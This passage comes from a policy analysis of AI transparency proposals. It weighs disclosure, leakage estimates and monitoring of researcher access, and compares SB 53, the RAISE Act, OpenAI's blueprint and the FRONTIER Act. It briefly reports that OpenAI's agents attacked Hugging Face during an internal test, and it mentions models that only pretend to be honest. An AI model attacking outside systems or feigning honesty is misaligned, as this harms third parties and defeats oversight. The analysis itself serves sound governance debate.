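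Nobody in this exchange had measured how much disclosure would speed up a rival, and it surely depends on what a company discloses. If a company gives notice that its model can break into well-protected computers, rivals learn that such a model is possible. If it publishes a table of scores, they also learn where the leader has improved most, which may hint at how. A rival with access to the model has something to copy. OpenAI's early warning about Astra suggests that at least one company could tolerate whatever advantage a simple notice gives its rivals.

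Companies could try to block outside researchers from using a model for advanced AI development. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from within the AI Futures Project, suggests such safeguards for publicly released models. But Kokotajlo wanted the researchers to work on alignment, and Ball pointed out that alignment research also makes models more capable. A filter strict enough to keep rivals from learning anything useful might therefore block much of the research that justified giving outsiders access.

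### Could foreign states and criminals use the information?

Kokotajlo thinks that safety cases and capability scores would mostly tell the Chinese government things it already knew from spying or that would not help it go faster. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, found it compelling that people at AI companies think China has already infiltrated them. That is a second-hand account of a belief and does not show what spies have taken. Kokotajlo's reply also leaves out criminal groups and countries with weaker intelligence services, which could learn a good deal from a public document.

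The AI 2040 plan contains the only estimates of how much research would leak. It puts the share of new algorithms leaked at about 67 per cent if companies published nearly everything, 47 per cent if they released only redacted reports, and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave the site.

These are very rough guesses. The six co-authors say they are not security experts and would like experts to make their own forecasts, including of how quickly the algorithms would leak. The result depends partly on how much progress comes from ideas that companies would publish, such as better model designs, and how much from large datasets that they would keep private.

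The difference between the first two figures matters most for judging publication. A secret project would have to find 33 per cent of the algorithms itself under full publication, compared with 53 per cent under the redacted reports. If every algorithm took equal effort to find, publication would cut the project's remaining work by about 38 per cent. But if the project had to find only 40 per cent under the redacted reports, the cut would be under a fifth, and if it had to find 70 per cent, the cut would be more than half.

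The ten requests do not ask for algorithms or code, so none of these percentages measures the harm of granting them. The estimates do imply that a lot leaks without publication, mainly in researchers' heads. Researchers at today's companies go home every night and often change employers. The estimates therefore support Kokotajlo's claim that determined rivals find out anyway, but he helped produce them, so they are not independent evidence.

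Criminals are a greater worry for the access request. The first commenter noted that companies had not shared models that lack the usual refusals, even with academics. He was reassured by the idea of heavy monitoring, particularly if each researcher had a limited allowance and people, assisted by AI, read about 0.1 per cent of the conversations.

Having staff read a random 1 in 1,000 conversations would be cheap. If ten thousand researchers each had 500 conversations a month, staff would have to read 5,000 of the 5 million. At ten an hour, this would take about three full-time employees. But if a researcher asked one dangerous question, there would be only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a person reading it, compared with about a 63 per cent chance of a person reading at least one if the researcher asked 1,000. Random checks would therefore discourage persistent misuse, but the company would have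 to rely on automatic filters to catch occasional misuse.

### Trade secrets and costs

Ball did not want OpenAI's research to become public property. He thought that would harm national security and economic competitiveness, and weaken companies' incentive to invest. He could support the 2024 proposal because its notices would not reveal companies' methods.

Safety cases are harder to separate from trade secrets. A convincing argument that a model is honest, rather than pretending to be, may depend on details of how the company trained it. Redacting those details protects the secrets but may remove the evidence outsiders most need to criticise. An independent expert could check the redacted passages, though someone would have to choose and pay the expert.

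The 2026 plan would do far more damage to trade secrets. The METR employee who wrote in Planned Obsolescence that total transparency would be nice also expected it to wipe out enormously valuable intellectual property and give up a large part of America's lead over China. Publishing a model specification would do no comparable damage.

Developers have proposed lighter rules. In *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic supports published safety frameworks and system cards, which it says would help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted while preserving "private sector agility". Anthropic has an interest in light rules, but it also accepts that a company can disclose some information and remain competitive.

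Writing the documents would cost a large developer little. Giving researchers access could cost much more, because someone has to pay for the computing. If each researcher used 1,000 dollars of computing a month, ten thousand researchers would cost 120 million dollars a year. That is 24 per cent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and 0.6 per cent for one with revenue of 20 billion dollars. A law could reduce the burden by basing the number of researchers on the company's size.

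### Would companies stop looking for dangerous abilities?

The early notice that Kokotajlo and Ball proposed depends on the company observing a major capability, so a company that feared the publicity could avoid giving notice by testing less often, choosing easier tests or defining the capability narrowly. The AI 2040 plan acknowledges a similar risk.

Even an honest company would give late notice if it tested rarely. If it tested every month, it would find a new capability about two weeks after it appeared, on average. If it tested twice a year, the average delay would be three months, during which the length of task its best model could do might grow by a factor of 1.7. A good rule would therefore set the testing schedule as well as the threshold.

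Companies have less commercial reason to look for deception than for hacking skill. Outside researchers could look for what a company would rather not find, which would make the notices harder to avoid, but their access would also create the greatest risk of copying. An inspector could check the testing schedule with much less risk to trade secrets.

Ball thought published documents would do little to steer companies towards some research methods over others, because companies need alignment to make good products. Kokotajlo agreed about current systems but expected the two goals to conflict later. He imagined a method that let researchers read a model's reasoning reliably but took three times as much computing power to reach the same performance. If a company had to publish a safety case, it would at least have to explain its decision publicly if it chose the model that needed less computing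 power.

Disclosure rules can also discourage companies from releasing models. *Beware delaying public deployment* names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the policies that could widen the gap between internal and public models, because their reporting duties apply when a company releases a model. The writer thinks such policies may do more harm than good, but is far from confident. If a company delayed a release, the public would learn less about AI while the company went on using its best model for research.

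This is probably a small problem with the two laws, since the leading companies already prepare system cards, but it is a good argument for the 2024 approach. A company that must provide a notice and a safety case for a model it uses internally can't avoid them by postponing the release. It could still try to hide the model, and a reader of Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* asked whether mandates would drive models underground. The main safeguard against this in the 2024 proposal is whistleblower protection.

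### Would anyone act on the information?

As Kokotajlo concedes, a transparency law would not end the race. Disclosure alone does not give anyone the power to stop a company, so people who want a slowdown need other laws too.

Information can still change what companies and governments do. OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms because of the angry reaction when they became public. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that governments would adopt Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent in response to the Hugging Face attack, and cut his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20. These are one person's estimates, and the three-point rise is small. The public also learned of that attack because the victim noticed it, not because of a disclosure rule.

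Timing is a bigger limit. SB 53 took effect almost a year after Wiener introduced it, so a legislature starting from nothing would probably be too slow to use the 3 to 9 months of extra warning that Kokotajlo's guess implies.

With fuller disclosure, software companies could fix flaws before a model that finds them goes on sale, and health officials could prepare if a model learned to help people make biological weapons. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave this reason when he told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to when they notice them. He also considers disclosure lighter than regulation, because it does not tell companies what they have to do.

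But outsiders must be able to understand what they receive. Transformer quotes an analyst who could not tell from OpenAI's published biological tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high risk, and who doubted that OpenAI could tell either. A safety case would help more than additional scores, because it requires the company to explain what the results mean.

### Which objections apply to which request

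| Request | Objections with the most force |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety plan | Companies may promise less so that fewer abilities count as major |
| 2. Early notice of capabilities | Less testing; possibly a faster race; too little time for new laws |
| 3. Model specification | Few; a company might stop writing one |
| 4. Safety cases | Trade secrets; descriptions of weak safeguards could help attackers |
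| 5. Whistleblower protection | A small risk to trade secrets, because reports go privately to government |
| 6. Promise not to train AGI in secret | Little effect without a way to check it |
| 7. Public leaderboard | A faster race; less testing; useful information for foreign states |
| 8. Access for ten thousand researchers | Copying by rivals; criminal misuse; cost |
| 9. Public comment and open criticism by staff | Accidental leaks of trade secrets; companies may ignore the comments |
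| 10. Outside inspection of training | Trade secrets; cost |

### Telling fewer people, or telling them later

A company could report only to officials, or to a chosen group, which would protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details away from criminals. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Brass and their co-authors propose that developers report safety-critical information to people in government, industry and civil society. They argue that developers could then manage risks better and policymakers could write better-targeted rules.

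Kokotajlo does not want to rely on a regulator alone. He told Lawfare that a regulator has few people, may lack expertise, may fall under the influence of the companies it oversees, and could treat companies unequally without outsiders noticing. The METR employee's experience supports part of this. Once METR could discuss the companies' answers more widely, peers raised many considerations that its small group had missed.

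Anonymous public notices, which Kokotajlo and Ball offered as an option, would spare a company some embarrassment and make it a less obvious target for thieves. They would do little to keep disclosure from speeding up a race, because competitors would still learn that the capability was possible. Anonymity would also make it harder for customers and legislators to pressure the right company, so it gives up a lot of accountability for modest protection.

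Delay works better for details than for the basic fact that a model is dangerous. If a company withheld a capability notice for three months, the public would lose most of the notice's benefit under Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the present gap. But the company could wait three months to describe a weakness it was still fixing without hiding the danger.

A law could combine these options by requiring a company to immediately give officials the full safety case and publish a named notice and a redacted version. The company would publish the redacted parts later, unless an independent reviewer agreed that they were still dangerous or commercially sensitive. On the leaderboard, it could publish broad ranges instead of exact scores. It could first give access to a few hundred researchers to test its monitoring before admitting thousands more.

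## Are the state laws adequate as a national standard?

SB 53 would be a useful national minimum but a poor national maximum. If Congress copied it and barred the states from adding to it, every large developer would have to publish a safety framework. But no state could make a developer announce a dangerous internal model, publish a model specification, or report a theft of model weights in which nobody was hurt. New York could lose its power to ask for more disclosure, and Illinois could lose its audit requirement.

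A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws. One that sets a *floor* overrides only weaker state laws, while one that sets a *ceiling* overrides stronger ones too. The proposals in Washington differ in what they would require and in whether they would set a floor or a ceiling.

### What SB 53 lacks

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. Two of the group's four complaints, the lack of verification and the lack of minimum standards, apply equally to SB 53 as a state law. The other two are mainly about problems that would arise if Congress copied the law.

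One concern is that a federal version of the state laws would be hard to update. California passes hundreds of bills a year and could correct SB 53 fairly easily, while Congress can take years to amend a law even when its members agree. The group therefore wanted a federal agency to have the power to change which developers and models the law covers, what a framework must contain and which incidents companies must report. New York's DFS office already has some of this power, since it can require more disclosure.

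SB 53 also lacks an emergency power. If a company found that a model already on sale posed a catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not require it to reduce the risk unless its own framework did. The group wanted federal experts to have the legal authority to respond. As an example of a better law, it praised the safeguards in New York's original RAISE Act, which New York repealed four months later.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules, including six state bills and the European Union's code of practice. Nearly all of them require developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a "minimum common denominator". The more demanding state bills failed, and those that became law mostly matched what companies already did. If Congress adopted these laws as the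 national standard, it would be copying requirements that industry had been willing to accept.

The European rules cover more models and more incidents. Their strictest duties start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and officials can add smaller models that they consider dangerous. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified, so a developer could have to report an incident to the EU that it did not have to report to any American state.

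CSIS found only three models above the American threshold in May 2026, all made by xAI or OpenAI, and about fifteen between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably too low, since it relies on outside estimates of computing power. Anthropic, which made none of the three, also already publishes a framework to comply with SB 53.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the shared parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws, build on them, and then pre-empt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) reviewed the plan line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

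The blueprint would improve on SB 53 in several ways. Any employee could safely report credible concerns about severe risks, including New Yorkers and the Californian engineers whom SB 53 doesn't protect. Companies would have to explain why any remaining risks were appropriately managed, which is close to requiring a safety case. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, would evaluate the most capable models before release. Certified outsiders would periodically examine internal models and progress towards AI that improves itself, but they would report to CAISI, not to the public.

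In one clause, OpenAI asked for less than the state laws require. It wanted reports of incidents "involving deployed models", while California and New York also cover models used only internally. Six weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, with help from an unreleased model. By August OpenAI had apparently recognized the problem, since it was asking California to cover training and evaluation.

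Khan's main worry is that pre-emption could free companies from SB 53 before the federal system worked. Congress could pre-empt state laws immediately, but developing the tests, definitions and assessors that the blueprint relies on would take years. She points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents count. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state duties in force until the matching federal ones began.

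She also doubts that the evaluations would restrain anyone. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so the check would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. She thinks Congress could set up disclosure quickly, because companies already publish suitable documents. She suggests that a regulator should also receive confidential, unredacted copies, which neither state requires.

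### What the White House has done

President Trump has opposed state AI laws but cannot repeal them. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order told the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

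The order could still pressure legislators. xAI and the Justice Department sued over a broader AI law in Colorado, and the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court ruled. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

The White House's objections extend to laws of this kind. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53. The bill used California's thresholds and 15-day reporting deadline but also required plans to protect children, and it died in the Senate. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would pre-empt state AI laws.

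After Anthropic's Mythos showed in April how many software flaws a model could find, the administration briefly considered requiring government review of models before release. The executive order Trump signed at the start of June only invited companies to give the government early access to their models. It replaced no state duty and added none of the items on the checklist.

The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary too. According to the Associated Press, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Outside auditors would be valuable if they could see how a company trains its models, but a company can leave the accord without breaking any law. California could still act against a large developer that misled the public about whether it was managing catastrophic risk as promised.

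### Two bills that would replace state duties

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June. It would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the draft otherwise resembled the three state laws but added twice-yearly audits of large developers.

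The draft Great American AI Act would have protected employees and contractors who reported breaches of federal AI rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) does not mention protection for reporting a danger when no law has been broken, a protection SB 53 gives safety staff.

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. One was Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, who later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years. Even if it doubles every seven months, it grows about 35-fold.

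Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It addresses most of the complaints by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Under the U.S. House text, the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and receive unredacted copies of what companies publish. Large developers would need yearly audits, and the biggest would also have to hire licensed assessors, who could see internal records and would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days.

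The bill would also cover some companies that the states' revenue test excludes. A developer that spent 2 billion dollars on AI over three years and earned 60 million would have the heavier duties, but one that sold nothing would not. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If more efficient training methods produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

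Californians would also lose some protection against misleading statements. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The federal bill's ban for all frontier developers would cover only statements in the transparency report that the company knew to be inaccurate or misleading. The biggest developers could also be penalised for a material misrepresentation or omission in the reports they submit after an examination by a licensed assessor. Neither provision mentions the confidential summaries of internal risks.

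The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Existing laws also appear to be covered, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The summary mentions no delay before pre-emption, while companies would have a year to publish their frameworks, so the gap that Khan feared could open.

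General laws would remain in force, including the consumer law that Attorney General Bonta used to sue OpenAI. SB 53's employee protections probably would too, since they fall outside the three subjects.

| Proposal | Checklist requests it would advance | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | 5 (whistleblowers), for all employees; parts of 4 (safety cases) and 10 (outside inspection) | State reports of incidents with models used only internally |
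| Great American AI Act draft | 5, for contractors and New Yorkers who report breaches of federal rules; perhaps part of 10 | Three years of new state rules |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | 1 (safety plan), with federal minimum requirements; part of 10 | California's and New York's wider bans on misleading statements; stronger state rules on the three subjects |

None of the three would require a published specification or early public notice of a dangerous capability, create a leaderboard, or give ten thousand researchers access to internal models. People who want those measures would have to persuade Congress to pass them or keep the states free to adopt them.

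### A federal floor after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would leave more protective state laws in force. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

According to Politico, as cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would cover more incidents and require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. That would reveal more about automated research than either state law does. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

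If federal law set a minimum that states could exceed, New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would stand if the federal one were longer. A federal deadline shorter than 15 days would override California's. New York could still require companies to publish their specifications. Courts would have to settle harder cases, such as when a state law sets a shorter deadline than the federal one but covers fewer incidents.

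Technology companies prefer a single rulebook. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A company can meet most of the requirements of both laws with one set of documents. The case for a single rulebook would be stronger if many states wrote their own audit and reporting rules.

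A federal minimum standard is far from certain. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes.

### State duties that a federal rule could already satisfy

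Both state laws let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's for one duty, reporting critical safety incidents. In California, Cal OES can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is about as strict as the state's rules or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow it. A developer that does so and breaks the federal requirements also violates SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance would become binding on it. Cal OES must withdraw its approval if the federal rule stops qualifying. New York has a similar arrangement.

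The FRONTIER Act's incident rules would probably qualify, since they set a 72-hour deadline and require a report of stolen weights even if no one has been injured. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, probably would not. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

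These clauses leave the decision with the states, and companies would still have to publish frameworks and transparency reports and file quarterly summaries. The clauses have had no practical effect so far because Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier AI.
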